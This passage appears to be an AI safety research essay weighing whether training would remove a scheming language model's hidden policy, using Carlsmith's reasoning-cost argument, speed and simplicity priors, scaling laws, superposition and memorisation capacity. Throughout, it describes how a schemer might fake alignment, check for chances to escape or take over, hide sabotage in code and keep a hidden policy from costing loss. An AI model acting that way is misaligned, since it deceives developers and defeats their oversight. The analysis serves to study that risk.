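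Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argues in forum comments that fine-tuning mostly selects a character. For a language model, being Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is not much stranger than being Harry Potter in fan fiction. A model trained to talk as Harry would settle into that character without knowing that it was really someone else. Roger considers it unlikely that fine-tuning produces some other character who pretends to be the assistant. He thinks a hidden policy is more likely to be a different character that an unusual context brings out. Such a character would not be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, because it would play no part in earning reward during training.

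Roger also discusses models that researchers had trained to have unusual characters. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, mostly fell very little. The exceptions were models trained to be poetic, flattering or humorous, and he would not expect those characters to do well on such questions. So a model can take on a new character without losing much knowledge. But these models had training data for their quirks and showed them openly, so the scores are only indirect evidence about a character that stays hidden.

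### The extra reasoning of a schemer

Carlsmith's main argument that training might select against schemers concerns the single planner's extra reasoning. Carlsmith divides it into three kinds:

- The model has to reason back from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training.
- It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over, often enough and accurately enough to avoid the traps that developers set.
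- It may also work against its developers while still under their control, for example by hiding weaknesses in the code it writes. It then has to carry out the sabotage, prepare excuses and keep its cover stories consistent.

People who worry most about scheming tend to expect all this to be easy for a sophisticated model. Carlsmith finds that plausible for the initial decision, less plausible for the checking, and least plausible for early sabotage. He compares the checking to choosing the right moment for a coup in a surveillance state, where the police control much of what people read and keep trying to trick them into revealing themselves. A model that checks too little may wait until humans have learned to control AI systems, while one that checks too much has less thought left for the task and may lose reward.

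Early sabotage is harder because it requires different behaviour. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act exactly as a loyal scientist would, but a saboteur could not. Sabotage that departs from what training rewards also loses reward by definition. A schemer can avoid both problems by doing nothing until it has a clear opportunity, but in the meantime its honest work may help humans prevent a takeover.

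This reflects the extra work that lying generally takes. An innocent suspect only has to remember where he was on the night of the murder, while the murderer has to invent an answer and keep it consistent with everything else. The amount of extra work depends on who is asking. Carlsmith gives the example of an adult who easily beats children at a bluffing game. The engineer who plans to leave her job has an even easier time, as long as nobody asks about her plans.

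### One part in a thousand against one in a million

To put a number on the cost, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps of computation in sequence on each input. Deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, and the network does not begin the task until it has decided. The decision then uses

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation that could have gone towards reward.

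Carlsmith weighs the extra reasoning against the weights that a schemer might save by having a simpler goal, which he puts at no more than one millionth of the network. He also gives a much lower rough bound for a model that already has 2⁵⁰ concepts. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one concept, so at one bit per weight the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 weights. He concludes that the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the savings from a simpler goal.

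A share of computation is comparable to a share of weights because, in a standard network, every weight in a layer is used in about one multiplication per token. Losing a thousandth of the computation is therefore similar to losing the use of a thousandth of the weights. On that basis, the reasoning takes up about a thousand times as much capacity as the simpler goal frees.

The 0.1 per cent figure is much less certain, and Carlsmith calls the calculation very hazy. A network with 120 layers, the number he cites from reports about GPT-4, would perform at most 1,200 steps at the same rate per layer, so the same ten steps would take about 0.8 per cent. If the network can work on the task while it is still deciding, the figure falls sharply. Both the extra computation and the saving might be too small to matter compared with other training choices, such as when developers stop training.

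Carlsmith mentions one further disadvantage of scheming, though he gives it little weight. Suppose two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a payment at the end that he will spend on something else. The first will probably be better at it, because all his tastes and habits concern bricks. A model whose habits all serve the trained task might similarly outperform one that has to derive its good behaviour from a distant goal. This argument is strongest if a model's goals and skills are hard to separate. If both models were planners that stored their goals separately from their skills, they could have the same habits.

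### Steps of computation and stored weights

The extra reasoning Carlsmith describes takes computation each time the model makes a decision, whereas a hidden body of knowledge or skill occupies weights even when the model isn't using it. Researchers often call these speed costs and complexity costs. A model can trade one for the other. For example, it can store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time, but it then needs some weights or an external memory to hold it. Carlsmith adds that the reasoning may also need weights, so the two costs are hard to separate.

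Not every conclusion can be stored. The value of doing well in training stays the same from one day to the next, but whether now is a good time to escape does not. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions in an episode, with 10,000 steps for each, and that deciding to do well and checking for an opportunity take ten steps each:

| What the model does | Extra share of computation |
|---|---|
| Decides and checks every time | 0.2% |
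| Stores the decision, checks every time | 0.1% |
| Stores the decision, checks once in 100 decisions | 0.001% |

The cheapest of these models misses any opportunity that passes between two checks.

In a standard network, skipping a thought saves no time, because every token passes through the same number of layers. The thought interferes with the task only if it delays the task or occupies units that the task could use. Ten steps in Carlsmith's network fill one layer out of 1,000. If they need only a hundredth of that layer's units, and the other units work on the task in the meantime, they take up 0.001 per cent of the network instead of 0.1 per cent. The steps then use width rather than delaying the task, like the hidden features in Huang and colleagues' model, and they raise the training loss only if the network is short of width.

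A switch can run alongside the task more easily than a single planner's reasoning can. A model with a switch works honestly by default, so the check matters only if it finishes in time to override the final output. A single planner has no reason to start the task until it has concluded that the task serves its goal, unless it has stored that conclusion.

Models that reason in writing differ because they can vary how long they think. A scheming thought of 50 tokens in a solution of 5,000 adds 1 per cent to the computation but needs no extra width. It also leaves a record that developers can read, though that record may be incomplete. In a later essay, Carlsmith points to initial evidence that schemer-like reasoning can sometimes happen within a single pass through the network, without appearing in the written text.

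### The case that speed and simplicity work against deception

Some researchers have proposed that a training process that favours fast programs may avoid selecting schemers. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that deceptive programs are slowed by the computation they spend on deceptive planning. However, favouring simple programs may have the opposite effect. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarises the view that deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones but slower.

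*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* analyses this trade-off with three programs that perform equally well in training. (A prior, here, is a tendency of training to favour some programs over others that perform equally well.)

| Program | What it has to store | What it has to compute each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | How to find the training goal | The task |
| Switch | How to find the training goal, its own goal, the check | The task and the check |
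| Single planner | Its own goal | The task, why it should do the task, and what training rewards |

The switch is slightly larger and slightly slower than the honest program, so neither preference favours it. The single planner can be smaller than the honest program, but it is slower. Which of the two training favours depends on the exchange rate between storage and time. Suppose that the honest program needs 1,000 weights to find the training goal, while the single planner needs ten for its own goal and 200 extra steps to work out the rest. If one step costs as much as a weights, the honest program is cheaper when

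1,000 < 10 + 200a

that is, when a step costs as much as about five weights or more.

The post's author expects that, at most reasonable exchange rates between storage and computation, storing an answer takes fewer resources than searching for it, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before it finds the right one. Chess programs offer some support. With a fixed amount of computation, they have steadily improved as programmers found better rules of thumb, and making up for a few years of these improvements takes exponentially more computation. Developers also have a reason to prefer speed, because a model that thinks for longer on each episode can train on fewer episodes with the same budget.

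The author proposes a training schedule that would strengthen this preference. Developers would use a network that can run its layers repeatedly before acting. They would start with few repetitions, train until performance stopped improving, and add a few more only if the results were not good enough. The honest program needs the fewest repetitions, so training should reach good performance before the single planner has enough repetitions to compete. The author also suggests measuring the exchange rate in existing models by comparing the resources a network needs to store a useful fact with those it needs to derive the fact again.

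One commenter objected that a competent planner has to work out what its surroundings reward whatever its goal is, so the schemer's extra time might be close to zero. The author replied that an honest model could then work out the training goal in the same way, and would not have to store it either. This reply preserves the honest program's advantage only if "find out what is wanted here and do it" is about as simple as the schemer's own goal. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports a different rebuttal, that with varied enough tasks and large enough models, preferences for speed and for simplicity may both select systems that learn for themselves, so a preference for speed need not rule out systems capable of deception.

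Pressure for speed can also damage performance. The post cites Evan Hubinger's objection that a network only just large enough to fit its training data tends to do unusually badly on new data. Its author thinks a moderate preference for speed would avoid most of this harm, but concedes that the speed argument fails for a model whose memory lasts between episodes, which can do its scheming once and spread the extra computation over later episodes. The argument also compares finished programs, so it does not apply to a model that acquires a bad goal early in training and then protects it.

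### Training runs that may not notice

A later post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, quotes Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 per cent and guesses that such penalties do not matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. Its reasons are that this kind of training leaves a lot of room for inefficiency and explores poorly.

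Both are easy to see in GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same prompt. If every answer begins with the same scheming thought, GRPO cannot compare them with answers that lack it. If some answers lack it, the difference in reward may still be tiny. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the model is right half the time, and each 1,000 tokens of reasoning lowers the reward by 0.01. A 50-token thought then lowers the reward by 0.0005, while random variation in correctness gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.5. Reducing the random error in the comparison to the size of that difference would take about two million answers with the thought and two million without it.

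The two posts therefore disagree less than they seem to. One describes training in which developers deliberately keep thinking time scarce, and the other describes training in which they mostly did not. The later post proposes experiments, and four of them bear on how a schemer would fare in training:

| Experiment | Predicted result | Author's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a model that opens its reasoning with a short scheming passage, then train it about as much as R1-Zero, with a mild penalty for length | The scheming survives | 75% |
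| Start from a model that always tries to guess how training will reward it | Its guesses soon become mostly correct, but its reasoning does not become much more malicious | 75% |
| Train a model to be nice when it answers directly and to scheme when it reasons first | This takes at least 1.5 times as many examples as training the scheming alone | 80% |
| Tell a model to think about the process that produced its training examples | It learns no faster than with an irrelevant instruction | 90% |

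The experiment with the scheming passage tests premise 4, that training acts on the drop in performance caused by scheming. Even if the passage remained, scheming might still lower performance, but by too little for training to correct. Even if it disappeared, the model might have stopped writing its plan down without giving it up.

The experiment with two modes comes closest to directly testing whether two policies are harder for a network than one. The author expects the model to need more examples because the same weights produce both kinds of output, which makes it natural for the model to have a similar personality in both. But that result would only show that two policies take more examples to learn. A model that needed 1.5 times as many could still end up equally good at both behaviours, so the experiment would also have to compare final losses to test premise 3.

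The author became less worried about scheming for other reasons. Reinforcement learning adds little information to what a model learned in pretraining and mostly teaches better ways to solve particular kinds of problem. The author therefore expects the model's written reasoning to stay close to the mostly benign human reasoning in its pretraining data. This lowered their estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25 per cent to 15 per cent for the first AI systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold.

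A commenter disputed part of the evidence, pointing to an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about how it would earn reward in many test environments. The author answered that most of these environments pressure the model to misbehave, and that scheming in ordinary training would be more telling. The commenter thinks DeepSeek's model does not scheme because it has no hidden long-term goal, since developers do not yet often train models on long tasks. If so, the lack of visible scheming is no evidence that the extra reasoning takes too many resources.

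## Whether frontier language models are short enough of capacity for a hidden policy to cost loss

A hidden policy consisting of a goal and a condition for acting on it might fit into a few dozen weights, while separate skills for scheming would take many more. Either would raise the training loss only if the model could otherwise have used those weights to predict better or earn more reward. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether large language models are short of capacity.

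In one sense they always are. The standard scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

and its size term, A/N^α, keeps falling as the number of weights N grows but never reaches zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which proposed this form, interprets the size term as the amount by which even a perfectly trained model of N weights falls short of an ideal predictor. By this law, a model that gave up some of its weights would always do worse.

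The formula cannot level off at a finite size, so it assumes that loss keeps falling as models grow and can't be used to prove it. Measurements agree with the assumption so far. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to over 500 training runs, with models of up to 25 billion weights, and no run reached a scale at which the loss stopped falling. The assumption also has some theoretical support. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) solves a simple language model exactly and shows that limited capacity is enough to make the loss depend on width, even without effects from training dynamics.

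### One per cent of the weights

If a hidden policy takes up 1 per cent of a model's weights and those weights do nothing else, the size term grows by a factor of 0.99^−α. Huang and colleagues give α as about 0.46 for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight language model that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced, so the size term would rise by about 0.46 per cent.

The value of 0.46 seems to be a mix-up, because in the Chinchilla paper it is the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the paper's fit, lists the original loss exponent as 0.339 and its own estimate as 0.348. The size term would therefore rise by about 0.34 or 0.35 per cent.

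Limited size accounts for only a small part of a large language model's loss. Videau and colleagues fitted the standard scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to their own runs, where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. They got E = 1.75, A = 500, α = 0.34, B = 710 and β = 0.31. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, like Chinchilla, these values give a size term of 0.103, a data term of 0.122 and a total loss of about 1.97. Losing 1 per cent of the weights would raise the total by 0.00035, or about 0.02 per cent, which about 1 per cent more training text would offset. If the hidden policy took only a million weights, as many as Carlsmith allows for one complex concept, the loss would rise by about 0.0000005.

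These figures are illustrations, not measurements. They extrapolate from models with fewer than 5 billion weights, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law predicts large runs poorly, and does worse the further it has to extrapolate. Videau and colleagues propose a different law, in which size and data interact:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

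On the paper's largest runs, the alternative law had an average error of 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard law. Under the alternative law, much more of the loss comes from limited size and data, and less from E. For the model with 70 billion weights, however, it predicts a rise in loss of about 0.0004, nearly the same as the standard law does.

### Ten directions out of a thousand

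The width-N model of Huang and colleagues gives a second estimate. The best network of width N keeps the N most useful features, so a hidden policy that takes up some of the width displaces the least useful of them. Suppose the i-th most useful feature has a utility of 1/i², which gives all the features together a utility of π²/6, or about 1.645. A network of width 1,000 omits every feature after the thousandth, and those have a total utility of 0.0010. If a hidden policy takes ten of the 1,000 directions, the network also omits features 991 to 1,000, which have a total utility of 0.00001. The omitted utility rises by about 1 per cent, and that increase is 0.0006 per cent of the utility of all the features.

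This is also an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how fast utility falls, because that determines how useful the thousandth feature still is. With a utility of 1/i^1.2, the same ten directions raise the unexplained part by only 0.2 per cent. But the unexplained part is now much larger, so the rise is 0.045 per cent of the total, over 70 times as much as before.

A behaviour that never occurs in training has zero utility, so both calculations measure how much the loss would fall if training replaced the hidden policy with something useful. Neither calculation provides a reason for the policy to exist or for training to keep it.

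### Features that share directions

In these two examples, the hidden policy does not share its weights or directions with anything else. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that language models instead rely on superposition, which means giving features directions that overlap. They do this because they have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in layers at most a few thousand units wide.

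They study a small network that compresses a list x of n features into m numbers and then tries to recover it:

y = max(0, W Wᵀx + b)

Row i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, as in the width-N model. Under strong superposition, it represents all of them, and the loss comes from overlaps, because each active feature slightly disturbs the output for the others. Among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

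κ² = (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. The loss in the toy network accordingly fell in proportion to 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequency.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The squared overlaps between the tokens' output directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91. So all these models were short of width, and making them 1 per cent wider would have lowered that part of the loss by about 0.9 per cent.

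The same theory, though, implies that a small hidden policy would add less loss. Take a layer of 4,000 units that holds 50,000 features. If a hidden policy reserves ten dimensions, κ² for the other features rises by about 0.3 per cent. If it instead adds ten features that share the layer with the rest, κ² rises by only 0.002 per cent. Even that overstates the effect of features that stay inactive, because they add nothing to the layer's activations and so cannot disturb the others. Honest features do slightly activate the hidden ones, typically by about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, of their own strength, but a threshold could block most of that. Only the parts of a hidden policy that are active in training, such as the check for an opportunity, would interfere with the honest policy.

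How far this carries over to whole language models is uncertain. Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy network rigorously, and they studied how models represent tokens, not what the intermediate layers compute. They expect depth to become the tighter limit above 70 billion weights. Computing with features also takes far more capacity than storing them, as the work on packing circuits found.

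Weight decay works against superposition. With strong decay, the toy network kept only its most frequent features. A feature that is never active would have nothing to offset the decay.

### Bits per weight

Measuring how much a model can store is another way to judge how full it is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, choosing each fact at random so that they knew how many bits it contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorize. The amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off once the model was full.

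Two further studies report lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained models to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much a small set of weights added to a trained language model can memorise, and reports its estimates as lower bounds.

| Study | What the weights stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 |
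| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, added weights only | 2.0 |

A hidden goal and its condition might fit in 40 bits, which would take up 20 weights at 2 bits per weight. A separate megabyte of plans and cover stories would take 4 million weights, or 0.0004 per cent of a trillion-weight model. However, the capacity measurements concern facts and random strings, and a skill may need far more weights than its shortest description suggests.

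Whether a large model has spare capacity depends on what it is expected to store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion weights could store. A model with a trillion weights could store over 100 times as much. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights.

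A language model's training text certainly exceeds what the model can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. They found that models trained on real text memorise individual examples until they are full, and then increasingly learn patterns that apply to many examples. One theory they mention is that a full model has to share information between examples to save room. If so, a shortage of capacity would also favour hidden policies that reuse the model's features for honest work, which take up the least room.

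Useless material can take up a lot of capacity if a model is trained to predict it. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful biographies with seven parts of junk text. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, it stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half as much. Without the token, even 1,000 exposures left the model with 1.3 times less useful knowledge than a model trained without junk that had seen each fact only 100 times. The junk competed for weights because predicting it lowered the loss, but storing a hidden policy does not lower the loss in this way.

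### Whether gradient steps would remove the policy

If a hidden policy raises the loss by 0.00035, premise 4 requires that training act on a difference of that size. Developers who compare finished models would probably miss it. Even the better law of Videau and colleagues was wrong by an average of 0.33 per cent on runs within the range of its own fit. On a loss of 1.97, that is about 0.0065, or 18 times the rise in question. (This is an error of prediction, not the variation between repeated runs, which would be the fairer comparison. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that small changes in the learning rate matter more than the random seed.)

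Variation between runs can hide a small difference between finished models, but gradient steps within a run are affected mainly by noise between batches. Suppose the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are independent. The average loss over a batch of 3 million tokens, the size Chinchilla's developers used later in training, then varies by about 0.0012, over three times the effect of the hidden policy. But a run of 1.4 trillion tokens has almost 500,000 such batches, and averaging over all of them reduces the noise to about 0.000002. A tiny slope, if one exists and stays steady, can therefore move the weights a long way over a long run.

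In the width-N model there is one. Suppose one of the network's directions points exactly at a hidden feature, and the network still lacks a useful feature with utility u. If the direction turns by an angle φ towards the useful feature, the loss falls by u sin²φ, and each gradient step increases φ by

η u sin 2φ

At φ = 0 this is zero, but the slightest disturbance starts the turn. With a step size of 0.05 and a starting angle of 0.01 radians, a useful feature with a utility of 1 takes about 50 steps to turn the direction halfway. In the example with utilities of 1/i², the most useful missing feature is number 991, with a utility of about one millionth. The same turn would take it about 45 million steps, while a run like Chinchilla's has fewer than a million.

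In this model, the more a hidden feature raises the loss, the faster training removes it, so a policy that raises the loss only slightly lasts a long time. Removal may be faster in practice, because the model assumes plain gradient steps. Chinchilla's developers used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and can speed up movement where gradients are small.

In a real network, there may be no gradient that favours removing the hidden policy, so training might never find an honest model of the same size even if that model would have a lower loss. This could happen in three cases. If the hidden policy runs on units that stay inactive throughout training, only weight decay acts on them, even if they could have been useful for something else. If the hidden policy shares its weights with honest behaviour, there may be no training step that weakens one without the other. And if the model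 is a single planner whose good behaviour depends on a hidden goal, removing that goal would at first raise the loss.

### Pretraining text and reinforcement learning

Timing further weakens premise 4. Carlsmith expects the least slack in pretraining, which computes a loss on every token. But a model has to understand its situation before it can scheme, so a schemer is more likely to appear late in pretraining or during the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning measures reward on its own tasks, not the loss on ordinary text. A hidden policy that formed during this stage could take over weights that held obscure facts from pretraining. The loss on ordinary text would rise slightly, but this would not affect training unless a task required those facts or developers were also still training on ordinary text.

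Reinforcement learning also seems to need little capacity. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* estimates that a few megabytes of written solutions are enough to turn an ordinary pretrained model into a reasoning model. Five megabytes, for example, is 40 million bits, which would take up 20 million weights at 2 bits each, or 0.002 per cent of a trillion-weight model. On these figures, a large model has enough room for what it learns from reinforcement learning, and a small hidden policy would hardly compete with that for capacity.

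The post uses the same kind of estimate to argue that scheming is unlikely. Its author guesses that making a model try hard takes at most a few kilobytes of information. But even one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, far more than the 40 that might specify a hidden goal and a condition. The author thinks a few kilobytes are not enough to point to scheming, because current models cannot easily guess how developers will grade them. On that view, training can more efficiently produce a character that simply tries in the right way.

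### Large policies in small models

Everything so far has assumed a small hidden policy in a large model. A policy with its own extensive skills would increase the loss much more in a small model trained for a very long time. Small models trained this long are common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that about 20 training tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers train small models on far more text because they are cheap to run. The model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens had almost 1,900 tokens per weight.

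The standard law, with the same fitted values as before, gives these illustrations:

| Model | Weights used only by the hidden policy | Rise in loss | Extra text needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1% | 0.0004 | 1% |
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 10% | 0.004 | 11% |
| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 1% | 0.0007 | 4% |
| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 10% | 0.008 | 59% |

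In the last row, the developer would need 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, because after so much training more text hardly lowers the loss and is a poor substitute for weights. The standard law may understate the effect. In the training runs that Videau and colleagues analysed, the benefit of an extra weight grew by about 35 per cent for every tenfold increase in data. Their law gives a rise in loss of 0.0015 in the third row, twice as much as the standard law.

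A loss of this size produces a stronger training gradient, and at the level in the last row a careful developer might notice that the model was worse than expected. The figures count only weights that the model does not use for honest work. If a policy uses 10 per cent of the weights but shares nine-tenths of those with honest work, the rows for 1 per cent apply.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, also works against a hidden policy, because the small model has less capacity and ordinary outputs contain no examples of the hidden behaviour. Compressing a finished model by rounding its weights differs from distillation in that no training loss guides what survives. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights to 8 bits lost no stored knowledge, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Rounding to 4 bits might damage a hidden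 policy, but it would damage honest skills as well.

Models deliberately trained to behave conditionally offer a rough check on these predictions. Korbak and colleagues' tagged models lost some programming ability, while Maini and colleagues' tagged model lost nothing on standard benchmarks. These results fit the calculations, but the tests are too coarse to confirm a 0.02 per cent rise in loss. A score of 70 per cent on a 1,000-question benchmark has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Both groups' models were also trained on examples of the second behaviour, so the weaker programming may not have come from a shortage of capacity.
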